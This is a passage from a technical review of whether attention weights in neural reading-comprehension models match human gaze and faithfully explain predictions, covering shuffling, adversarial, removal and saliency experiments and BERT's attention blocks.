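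The paper says that all nine XLNet models always answered correctly. The correlation of −0.16 implies at least a few errors, because a correlation is undefined when one of the variables never changes. Still, accuracy hardly varied, so there was little for the divergence to explain. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that human-like attention is useless to a Transformer.

The comparison also depends on which weights are used. The LSTM and CNN compute attention over words and then over sentences, and the second step put nearly all its weight on one sentence. Sood and colleagues used only the word weights, so they may have discarded the part of the model that did most to select the evidence. From XLNet they took only the last of 24 layers.

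### Gaze with an exam question in mind

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, used far more data and examined every layer. They took 800 high-school questions from RACE, each with its own passage, and had 25 Chinese students with good English answer each one. The students saw the question first and then had up to two minutes to read the passage. Their bonus shrank the longer they read, which encouraged them to look for what they needed. They got 77.9% right, compared with 47.6% for the Stanford reader and an average of 73% for three Transformers (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task.

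The Transformers compute their answer from a special token at the start of the input. Each has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so every passage word gets 144 attention weights from that token. Zou and colleagues used linear regression to find the combination of these weights that best predicts reading time, then correlated the predicted times with the actual times.

| Predictor | Correlation with reading time |
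|---|---|
| Similarity to the words of the question | about 0.2 |
| Stanford reader's attention | about 0.1 |
| Untrained Transformers, regression on 144 weights | about 0.3 |
| Pretrained Transformers, regression on 144 weights | about 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned Transformers, plain average of 144 weights | 0.3 |

With regression, fine-tuning improved on pretraining for questions about particular facts, causes and inferences, but not for questions about the passage's theme, title or purpose.

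The most revealing row is for the untrained Transformers, which Zou and colleagues added in a later version of the paper. These networks have random parameters, yet they predict reading time three times as well as the trained Stanford reader. Word length probably explains much of this. Transformers split long words into several tokens, and Zou and colleagues added up the weights of each word's tokens. With perfectly even attention, a three-token word gets three times the weight of a one-token word, and people also spend longer on long words. A correlation of 0.3 with gaze can therefore arise in a model that has not been trained on any text.

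The regression also favors the Transformers, because it is fitted to the best mixture of 144 sets of weights, while the Stanford reader has only one set. The plain average is a fairer comparison, and at 0.3 it still beats the Stanford reader, though that figure also includes the effect of word length.

Zou and colleagues statistically removed the effects of word length, frequency, predictability and position on the screen from the reading times. The Transformers' weights still predicted the remaining reading time with a correlation of about 0.3. Other people had marked up to five key words per passage as relevant to the question, and removing the effect of that relevance as well lowered the correlation to about 0.2. So the weights account for only about 4% of the variation in reading times that remains after all these factors are removed.

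To isolate the role of the task, a further experiment had twenty people read 96 of the passages without knowing the question. The pretrained and fine-tuned models predicted their reading times equally well. When other groups read the same passages with the question in mind, the fine-tuned models predicted reading times better than the pretrained ones, though only slightly for native English speakers. Early layers responded to features such as word length whether or not the model had been fine-tuned, but late layers responded to the marked key words only after fine-tuning. Training on questions thus moves some of a Transformer's attention towards the text that people consider relevant, even without gaze data.

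It is less clear whether the models need that text. Malmaud and colleagues cite a finding that RoBERTa, one of the three Transformers, can correctly guess the answers to 47% of RACE questions without the passage. Zou and colleagues also accept that human-like attention may be only one of several ways to do the task well.

Their results suggest a reason why Sood and colleagues found XLNet's attention so unlike people's. Attention in the last layer follows relevance to the question, but the study's participants were native speakers, whose reading times relevance affects only weakly. Attention in the earlier layers, which Sood and colleagues left out, follows word length and frequency.

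### Attention as a pointer to marked text

*Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) compares gaze with marked answers on the same passages. The researchers recorded the gaze of people who knew the question as they read paragraphs from a multilingual version of SQuAD in English, Spanish and German. They tested how well gaze and the attention of four Transformers pick out the answer. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen answer word ranks above a randomly chosen other word, so chance is 50%.

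Gaze scored between 59% and 73%. Attention from the first layer, the last layer and rollout mostly scored below 65%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the input words, scored from about 67% to 96%. Brandl and colleagues had excluded questions that the model got mostly wrong, so the networks had found the answers, but the averaged attention weights didn't reflect this well. The gaze scores are probably too low, because webcams track eyes poorly. On a subset of the English texts, a group of volunteers with better recordings had median scores of 77% to 81%.

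In ERASER, people marked the evidence for an answer rather than the answer itself. DeYoung and colleagues trained reading models with output-layer attention and ranked the words of each passage by weight. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of words so far that belong to the evidence, and recall is the share of the evidence found so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a random ranking scores roughly the proportion of words that are evidence. For comparison, they also ranked words by gradient (how strongly a small change to the word affects the output) and by LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the effects.

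| Dataset | Reader's F1 | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The task in FEVER is to decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim, and in Evidence Inference it is to decide what a clinical trial found. The last two attention scores are high, but this is probably an artefact. If all words have equal weight, the curve has only two points, a conventional starting point with a precision of 1 and the point where the list includes every word. The area under the line between them is (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507 for Evidence Inference and (1 + 0.074)/2 = 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the reported scores. Both readers also performed poorly at their task.

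On the two remaining datasets, attention is slightly better than chance for MultiRC and no better for FEVER, scoring 0.07 and −0.01 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention matches people's markings better than the other two methods do, but LIME matches them better on FEVER. FEVER is more informative than MultiRC because its reader works well. Its evidence also isn't especially hard to find, since a BERT model trained on the marked sentences picked out the evidence words with an F1 of 0.81.

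However, focused attention can score poorly on this measure even when it falls on the evidence. If 60 of a passage's 300 words are evidence, and a reader puts nearly all its weight on two of those 60 and ranks the rest at random, it scores only about 0.26, against 0.21 for a random order. Attention on MultiRC could therefore locate the evidence quite well despite scoring only slightly above chance. The total attention weight on the evidence words would settle this, but ERASER doesn't report it. The objection is weaker for FEVER, because attention that regularly put its heaviest weights on evidence words should have scored at least somewhat above chance.

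ExpMRC reports no score for attention, but Cui and colleagues tested simpler methods that can serve as baselines for it. On the SQuAD portion, choosing the sentence that contains the model's answer gives an evidence F1 of 89.6, close to the human 92.9, so any attention module that finds the answer would do well there. On the portion made from school exams, choosing the sentence most similar to the question and the chosen option gives only 42.5, while people reach 90.5. Even choosing the sentence most similar to the correct option, which removes the effect of the model's wrong answers, gives only 49.9 on the development set. Word overlap is of limited help on these exam questions, so they would be a much better test of whether attention finds evidence.

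### Comparisons since 2025

Newer studies have not produced a consistent estimate of how closely attention matches gaze. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes patterns that vary with the model, the layer and the measure. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) tested several variants of attention against human reading times, and the ranking of the variants changed with the layer and the training data. Most of the differences were too small for firm conclusions.

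*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) asks a more useful question: whether the model's answers depend on the heads whose attention resembles human gaze. It uses sequences of symbols rather than passages. After A A A B A A A, for example, the next symbol should be B. People looked at the single earlier B, and a group of "novelty heads" in all 17 language models tested also attended to it. But in five of the eight patterns, including this one, the odd one out is also the answer. The correlation between these heads and human gaze averaged 0.47 on those five patterns and 0.12 on the other three.

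The novelty heads contributed little to the models' output, but another group of heads that does contribute attended to the same symbol on the same five patterns. An attention map would show both groups attending to the answer, and only an intervention on the heads could show which group affects the output.

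## Tests of whether attention weights explain a prediction

In June 2019, Jain and Wallace published experiments testing the assumption behind attention maps that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They reasoned that if this is true, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. They found that neither holds consistently. Other researchers have since repeated, extended and disputed the experiments.

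The networks were simple, with a bidirectional recurrent encoder and a single attention module at the output layer. As in the Stanford reader, the text affects the output only through the weighted average of the encoder's states, so attention is more likely to explain the output here than in BiDAF. Most of the datasets involve classifying a text, such as a film review, with no question. The others include the CNN reading comprehension questions and bAbI, a set of generated stories with questions that depend on one, two or three of the sentences.

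### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. They computed the gradient with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the network again and records how much the output probabilities change. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, then compared the attention ranking with the other two using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.20 means that the rankings agree on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

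| Dataset | Reader's accuracy | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 64% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 100% | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 48% | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 62% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so a word's state contains nothing from its neighbours. Jain and Wallace expected a higher correlation there, and the algebra shows why. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient for word i is

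gᵢ = α₁D₁ᵢ + … + αₙDₙᵢ,

where Dⱼᵢ is the effect that word i can have on the output through the state at position j. In the averaging encoder, every term except αᵢDᵢᵢ is zero. The gradient is then proportional to the word's own weight, and a high correlation is largely built in. With a recurrent encoder, a word can have a large gradient because of the weight on its neighbours. The contrast between the two encoders is therefore good evidence that mixing in the encoder causes much of the disagreement.

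The weights are easiest to interpret in a network that encodes each word without its context, but such a network is much less accurate. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) trained a network of this kind that answered 37.4% of the CNN questions correctly, compared with 63.1% with a recurrent encoder. The network without context did slightly worse than always choosing the most frequent entity that the question doesn't mention. On the easiest bAbI task, removing context lowered accuracy from 99% to 42%.

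A τ of 0.20 is also hard to interpret for a long article, because τ depends very little on the words with the highest weights, which are the only ones a person sees in an attention map. The CNN articles average 761 words, or about 289,000 pairs of words, and only 2.6% of those pairs include one of the ten highest-weighted words. If two rankings agreed perfectly on every pair with a top-ten word and were random otherwise, τ would be about 0.03.

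Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words might add noise, but argued that such noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet the agreement between those two measures was, on average, over 0.2 higher than either one's agreement with attention. This is a good reply to the objection that the low-ranked words are pure noise, but it doesn't show that attention misses the most important words. Jain and Wallace allowed that agreement might be strong at the top of the ranking.

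Mohankumar and colleagues instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores rather than their ranks, so a few large values dominate it. The correlation between attention and gradients was 0.58 on CNN, and 0.56, 0.16 and 0.39 on the three bAbI tasks. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) also argues for Pearson, because tiny differences in score can reorder a ranking. By this measure, attention on CNN matches the gradient moderately well on which words stand out. The match is weaker on the two harder bAbI tasks, but the reader tested on them answered under half of the questions correctly.

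A more basic objection is that low agreement counts against attention only if the other measures are right. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five newer methods for scoring words, on sentiment and sentence-pair tasks. For a recurrent network, the average τ between attention and each method ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they used attention rollout, and the range was 0.05 to 0.27. But in DistilBERT the other methods barely agreed among themselves either, except where one was built on another. The τ between LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a neutral input, ranged from 0.00 to 0.15. On all five datasets, rollout agreed with DeepLIFT more closely than LIME did.

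In one film review, most of the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average rank correlation (τ) across all of them was 0.01. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention. They got similar results with Pearson correlation on their datasets, so changing the measure is not enough. Their conclusion seems right for Transformers. For the recurrent CNN reader, the correlation is still some evidence against interpreting each word's weight literally, especially since the averaging encoder shows where the disagreement comes from.

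### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace next shuffled the attention weights among the words, keeping the trained network and its states fixed. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output, measured by the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

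Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the model's output, even when one word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out on the attention map, but shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that such a map is misleading if it suggests that "waste" produced the prediction.

CNN behaved differently. Jain and Wallace published the CNN result only as a plot, and Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out in their reply that it shows considerable difficulty in preserving the answers under shuffling. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured the effect on accuracy with similar networks:

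| Attention weights | CNN | bAbI, one sentence | bAbI, two | bAbI, three | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 63.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Shuffled after training | 8.6% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 26.1% | 85.6% |
| Made equal after training | 7.5% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 30.7% | 84.4% |
| Equal during training as well | 32.6% | 51.7% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 89.9% |

Shuffling the attention weights changes predictions much more in reading comprehension than in classifying film reviews, probably in part because the tasks differ. Many words in a negative review show that it is negative, so it matters little which of them get the weight. A CNN question has one correct entity among many, and shuffling moves the weight to random words in a long article.

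Mohankumar and colleagues found a further reason in the similarity of the states. The more alike the states are, the less the blend depends on the weights. The researchers measured similarity as the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text, which is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. The average was 0.69 for film reviews and 0.45 for CNN articles.

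Vashishth and colleagues argue instead that without a question, the weights work as a gate that lets more or less of each word through, rather than as attention, because each word's score depends only on its own state. With a question, the scores depend on both texts. That difference seems less important than how many words carry the answer. Even without a question, as with a film review, a word's weight also depends on the other words' scores through the softmax, so the module is not a simple gate.

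When a network is trained with learned weights, its final layer never receives an equal average of 761 states, so some of its failure on CNN when the weights are made equal is due to unfamiliar input. Training with equal weights (last row of the table) removes that problem and shrinks the drop from 56 points to 31. The unfamiliar input therefore accounts for about 25 points. The remaining 31 are the benefit of learned attention in this design, somewhat more than the 24 points Hermann and colleagues found.

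Shuffling the weights therefore gives opposite results for the two kinds of task. In a CNN reader, the answer depends on which positions get the weight. This dependence is necessary for the weights to explain the answer, but not sufficient, because the state at a high-weight position can contain information from other words.

Vashishth and colleagues also had people judge whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. On bAbI, the prediction was correct and the words relevant in 97% of cases. After the weights were shuffled, only 24% of predictions on bAbI were correct, compared with 84% on film reviews. They conclude that attention reflects the reasoning behind the output in tasks with two texts. The judgements show only that the weights look plausible to people, so this conclusion rests on the shuffling results, which support the weaker claim that the predictions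 depend on the weights.

### Different weights for the same answer

Jain and Wallace also searched, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, because random shuffling rarely finds such weights. They measured the difference in weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69. In every dataset they found many examples where very different weights gave nearly the same output, including some where one word originally had a high weight.

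In one of their bAbI examples, the story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original weight is on the second "garden". The search moved it to the first, and the output changed by 0.003. In the CNN example, the question leaves out a government minister's name, and the search moved the weight from one mention of the minister to another.

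Wiegreffe and Pinter found this unsurprising, since the alternative weights still select the right word. Whether it is a problem depends on what the map is meant to explain. If the claim is that the reader answered "garden" because it attended to the word "garden", both maps support it. If the claim is that the reader used the sentence about Sandra, the two maps conflict, and the output is compatible with either. The second claim is usually more interesting in reading comprehension because it concerns the evidence rather than the answer word. Training doesn't resolve the conflict, since even a pointing reader gets the same reward for either mention.

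Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was to how Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights. Jain and Wallace replaced them by hand, separately for each text, whereas the network computes them with parameters it learned together with all its others. An average film review has 179 weights that combine into a single number, so many combinations will give the same result. No attention module had produced the alternative weights, and a trained module might never do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

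Jain and Wallace had themselves said that the module might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights and that several explanations could be valid. If several were, they thought a model should highlight all of them. Their result is still useful, though limited. The original weights describe how the network formed its blend for the bAbI question, but the answer didn't depend on giving the second "garden" more weight than the first.

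### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiment convincing and designed four tests to replace the search for alternative weights. They ran these tests on binary classification tasks and left question answering to future work.

They first trained networks with equal attention weights to find out whether each task needs attention. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than a point, so they dropped these, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept four datasets: patient records labelled for diabetes, patient records labelled for a type of anaemia, single sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB).

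Wiegreffe and Pinter then retrained the network with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary from run to run. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST. They varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records were less remarkable than they looked.

Another test copies the attention weights from a recurrent network into a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, the simpler network should do well when it has to use them.

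The last test addresses their objection to weights set by hand. They trained a complete second network, the adversary, to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. Its loss for each text is

(distance between the outputs) − λ × (divergence between the attention weights),

so a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. They also transplanted the adversary's weights into the simpler network. The scores are F1:

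| Dataset | Recurrent, learned attention | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, own learned weights | Simple, weights from recurrent network | Simple, weights from adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
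| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention is not arbitrary and captures some general importance of words. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, so they don't regard these weights as an equally good explanation. They also found that a trained adversary must change its outputs more to move its attention as far as a separate search for each text can. They conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate.

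The transplant results are strong evidence that the original weights mark informative words. But they show that the weights help another network, which is closer to localisation than to faithful explanation. At the setting used for the table, the IMDB adversary scored an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original network. Its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, although its attention was nearly as different as possible, with a divergence of 0.615. When the simple network used the adversary's weights, it scored 0.700, compared with 0.863 using equal weights. So a network of this design can classify reviews just as well with attention that doesn't help find the informative words. The beer-review networks of Zhou and colleagues had reached high accuracy in a similar way without adversarial pressure on their attention.

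Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and that researchers should therefore hesitate to look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They still think attention provides plausible explanations and partial insight into the network.

The equal-weights test by Vashishth and colleagues is the only one with a clear result for reading comprehension. CNN readers depend on their learned attention far more than any of these classifiers do. Training an adversary on CNN as well would be informative. The adversary could probably move its weight between mentions of the answer, as the separate search did. It is harder to predict whether it could stay accurate with the weight on other words, since those words' states might carry the answer.

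### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that doesn't depend on whether a state represents its own word. They examined only whether attention ranks the states correctly, which they describe as the lowest standard it might be expected to meet. They set the weights of some states to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the network's decision changed. In all their tasks, the network classified either reviews by rating or questions by topic.

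The first test compared removing only the highest-weighted state with removing a random one. Removing the highest-weighted state usually had the larger effect. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision, even in networks whose final attention covered only about four to sixteen sentences.

Another test was to remove states in order of weight, highest first, until the decision changed, and count the removals. If the high-weight states are the reason for a decision, removing a few of them should change it. In the networks with attention over individual words and a recurrent encoder, most of the text often had to be removed before the decision changed.

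A late change in the decision doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. Suppose three states have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and all support the same decision. If the top one is removed, the other weights are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4 and the decision stays the same, even though the ranking may be accurate. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed states in other orders. If another order changes the decision sooner, the decision depends on a smaller set of states that the attention ranking didn't put first.

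Ranking states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often required fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it required fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it required more. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight usually did slightly better still. The attention order was generally better than a random order, so the weights carry information about importance, but alone they omit how each state affects the decision.

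Decisions changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only two neighbours on either side, than with a recurrent one. They changed sooner still with no encoder, and attention then ranked the states about as well as the gradient or better. Removing the encoder lowered these classifiers' accuracy by only 3 to 6 points when attention covered individual words. The corresponding loss on the CNN dataset was 26 points, so removing the encoder is a much less practical remedy for reading comprehension models.

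Mohankumar and colleagues applied the removal test to question answering. Removing states in order of attention weight changed the decision quickly, even with an ordinary recurrent encoder, because the weights tended to fall on the answer words in the passage. Once the states at those words were removed, the network could no longer give the right answer. This is the best result for attention in any of these tests, and it agrees with the effect of shuffling on CNN.

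A quick change in the prediction is still partly a consequence of the task, because erasing the answer's states removes what the network has to return. The change is therefore little evidence of why the network preferred that candidate to another. Serrano and Smith also warn that in tasks with a much larger set of possible outputs, almost any removal might change the decision. A test of an explanation for the choice would have to keep the answer words and remove the supporting text, such as "Sandra" in the bAbI story.

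Mohankumar and colleagues also tested their remedy, which trains the network to keep its states distinct. On CNN, it raised the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients from 0.58 to 0.75 but lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 58.2%. On the easiest bAbI task, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.91 with no loss of accuracy. Making attention more interpretable may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the text is hard.

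### What each test assumes

None of these tests measures faithfulness directly. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions on which such tests rely, without endorsing them.

Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes while the input and output stay the same must be unfaithful. But a model might find "garden" in the bAbI story by either of two routes, and an account of each route would be correct for the run in which the model took it.

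Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary relies more on the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is also doubtful, because one reader might answer the fish-oil question from the article and another from the words "fight prostate", and both would say "cancer". If two networks have the same outputs but different attention, they may work differently, in which case both attention maps could be faithful.

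Removal tests assume linearity, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If a passage mentions the answer twice, deleting either mention alone may not change the prediction even though deleting both does, and a single score per word cannot represent this interaction.

These assumptions never hold completely, so someone can nearly always construct a counterexample to an explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness graded by degree. The results so far illustrate their point, since attention explains CNN answers fairly well under shuffling and removal but explains film review predictions poorly.

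Neely and colleagues suggest trying several explanation methods and having people check which fits their intuition for the use in question. This advice conflicts with the position of Jacovi and Goldberg, by whose argument it would select for plausibility. The approach may be reasonable for a content moderator who needs to find the problematic part of a post, but a developer cannot use it to learn what the model did.

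Bastings and Filippova describe a stricter view, held by Grimsley and colleagues, that attention can't be a causal explanation at all. A causal explanation requires changing one variable while everything else stays constant, which Grimsley and colleagues argue is impossible for attention in a deep network. In the single-module networks of 2019, one can at least hold the states fixed while changing the weights. In a Transformer, changing one layer's weights also changes the states passed to all later layers. Bastings and Filippova also note that models can be trained to show misleading attention.

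### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova thought much of the dispute was unnecessary. Most of these papers aim to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for that purpose. Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers who judge attention against gradients don't just use the gradients.

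Saliency methods score each input word by its effect on a chosen output f. Bastings and Filippova distinguish a word's saliency from the output's sensitivity to it. Take an output f = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 4. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so the output is more sensitive to the first input. But the contributions are 0.2 and 2, so the second did much more to produce this particular output. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the contributions:

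saliency of word i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs that run from a blank text to the real one, because a gradient can be close to zero once the network is confident. Occlusion replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in f. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Brandl and colleagues tested on marked answers, is also a saliency method.

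These saliency methods all cover the whole computation from the words to the output, including the encoder and any path that bypasses attention. They also apply to one output at a time, so they can give different scores for "Lamborghini" and for a rival candidate. Attention weights are only slightly easier to get, since a gradient takes one line of code and one additional backward pass through the network. When the two have been compared at finding marked answers or evidence, saliency has often done better, but not always.

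Saliency methods also have problems, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Blanking out a word may produce a text unlike anything the network saw in training, and that alone can change the output. A list of scores also doesn't show how words combine. For "Where is Sandra?", both "Sandra" and "garden" might score highly, but this wouldn't show that the network connected them.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a more worrying result from image classification. As a check on saliency methods, researchers compared the maps of trained networks with those of networks that had random parameters or had learned from random labels. Only two of the methods tested fully passed. Most of the others produced very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything. Later work suggested that the outcome depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a method that fails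 the check in one setting may still be useful in another.

Together with the disagreement that Neely and colleagues found in DistilBERT, this weakens the idea that replacing attention with saliency would settle the question. Saliency methods are still the better choice for explaining an output in terms of its input words, because they at least measure the right quantity. Bastings and Filippova add that attention remains worth studying as part of how a model works, and that it may be a useful explanation for other users and purposes.

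### The dispute up to 2026

Both sides of the 2019 exchange still have followers. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one. It also checks how predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are removed. This tests whether the model uses those sentences, and it is more informative if one also removes other sentences for comparison, as Serrano and Smith did.

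*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the stricter position that examining attention weights cannot establish a cause without intervening on the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone, as Serrano and Smith found when they multiplied the two.

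Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the question to small language models that generate text. They thought articles, prepositions and punctuation marks might help a model carry information through a sentence. Replacing or inserting such tokens affected predictions in some models, so they added a constant to the tokens' attention scores in every layer and head to see whether more attention to them would help.

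The average weight on the tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve overall. There was no effect on GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama, some sign of harm in a three-billion-parameter Llama, and a mixed effect in OPT-1.3B that came to about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the content of their states rather than the amount of attention they receive, and that average attention is largely descriptive.

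The evidence is limited because the study confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, but looked for effects on prediction at distances of 40 to 90. It also ran the two Llama models with only two seeds each. Averaging over all heads could hide a few that matter a great deal. The result also does not show whether a language model's answer depends on the heads that attend to the evidence, because the study raised attention to punctuation and function words rather than to the text that answers a question.

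## Attention heads in pretrained Transformer readers

Readers built for reading comprehension went out of use soon after 2018, when BERT overtook them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained a Transformer on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task with almost no new parts. BERT raised the best F1 score on SQuAD to 93.2, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF two years earlier. Its design also dropped the separate attention module whose weights people had been plotting.

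BERT takes the question and the passage as one sequence: a classification token, the question, a separator, the passage and another separator. In every layer, every token can attend to every other. BiDAF encoded the two texts separately before comparing them, whereas BERT's self-attention encodes and compares them at the same time.

BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads, and the large version has 24 layers of 16. Nobody assigned the heads tasks. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found heads that attend to separators, heads that attend to a fixed offset such as the previous token, and heads that spread their weight over the whole text. They also found a few that follow grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. For a question of 12 tokens and a passage of 150, the 144 heads compute about 3.9 million weights,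 while the Stanford reader would compute 150. Anyone who wants to plot BERT's attention has to choose a layer, a head and a token to start from.

For SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues added only two trained vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P(start = i) = softmaxᵢ(S · Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the token's state after the last layer. This is pointing, as in the Attention Sum Reader, with one important difference. That reader compared the passage states with a question vector, but S is the same for every question. In BERT, the question can affect the answer only by changing the states of the passage tokens.

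### The four blocks of an attention matrix

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual multi-aspect explainability analyses on machine reading comprehension models*, divided each head's weights into four blocks. Each row of the matrix belongs to the token that attends, and each column to a token it attends to. Information travels in the opposite direction, from the column's token to the row's. With the question "Where did Mary meet John?" and the passage "Mary met John in Paris", the blocks could work like this:

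| Block | Example | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Question to question | "Where" attends to "meet" | a question state that represents a request for a meeting place |
| Question to passage | "Where" attends to "Paris" | a question state that contains a candidate answer |
| Passage to question | "Paris" attends to "Where" | a passage state that records a match with the question |
| Passage to passage | "Paris" attends to "met" | a passage state that records what happened in Paris |

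The two mixed blocks, question-to-passage and passage-to-question, correspond to the two directions of a similarity matrix, and the passage-to-passage block corresponds to self-matching. In BiDAF, a passage word's weights over the question always sum to 1. BERT instead applies the softmax to the whole row, so a passage token's weights sum to 1 across the question, the passage and the special tokens together, and the question's share can be anything from 0 to 1.

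The blocks also differ in size. In the example with 12 question tokens and 150 passage tokens, the question-to-question block has 144 weights, each mixed block has 1,800, and the passage-to-passage block has 22,500.

### What happens when a block is missing

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on CMRC 2018, a Chinese dataset with the same format and about 10,000 questions. To disable a block of the attention matrix, they set its attention scores to −10,000 before the softmax, which makes its weights practically zero and rescales the rest of each row to sum to 1. They did this to readers already trained normally, and to others throughout fine-tuning so the network could adapt. The results are percentages of exactly correct answers, averaged over five runs.

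| Disabled block | SQuAD, after training | SQuAD, during training | CMRC, after training | CMRC, during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Question to question | 40.5 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 60.1 |
| Question to passage | 77.5 | 79.9 | 56.4 | 64.5 |
| Passage to question | 4.4 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| Passage to passage | 6.9 | 34.4 | 28.6 | 16.3 |

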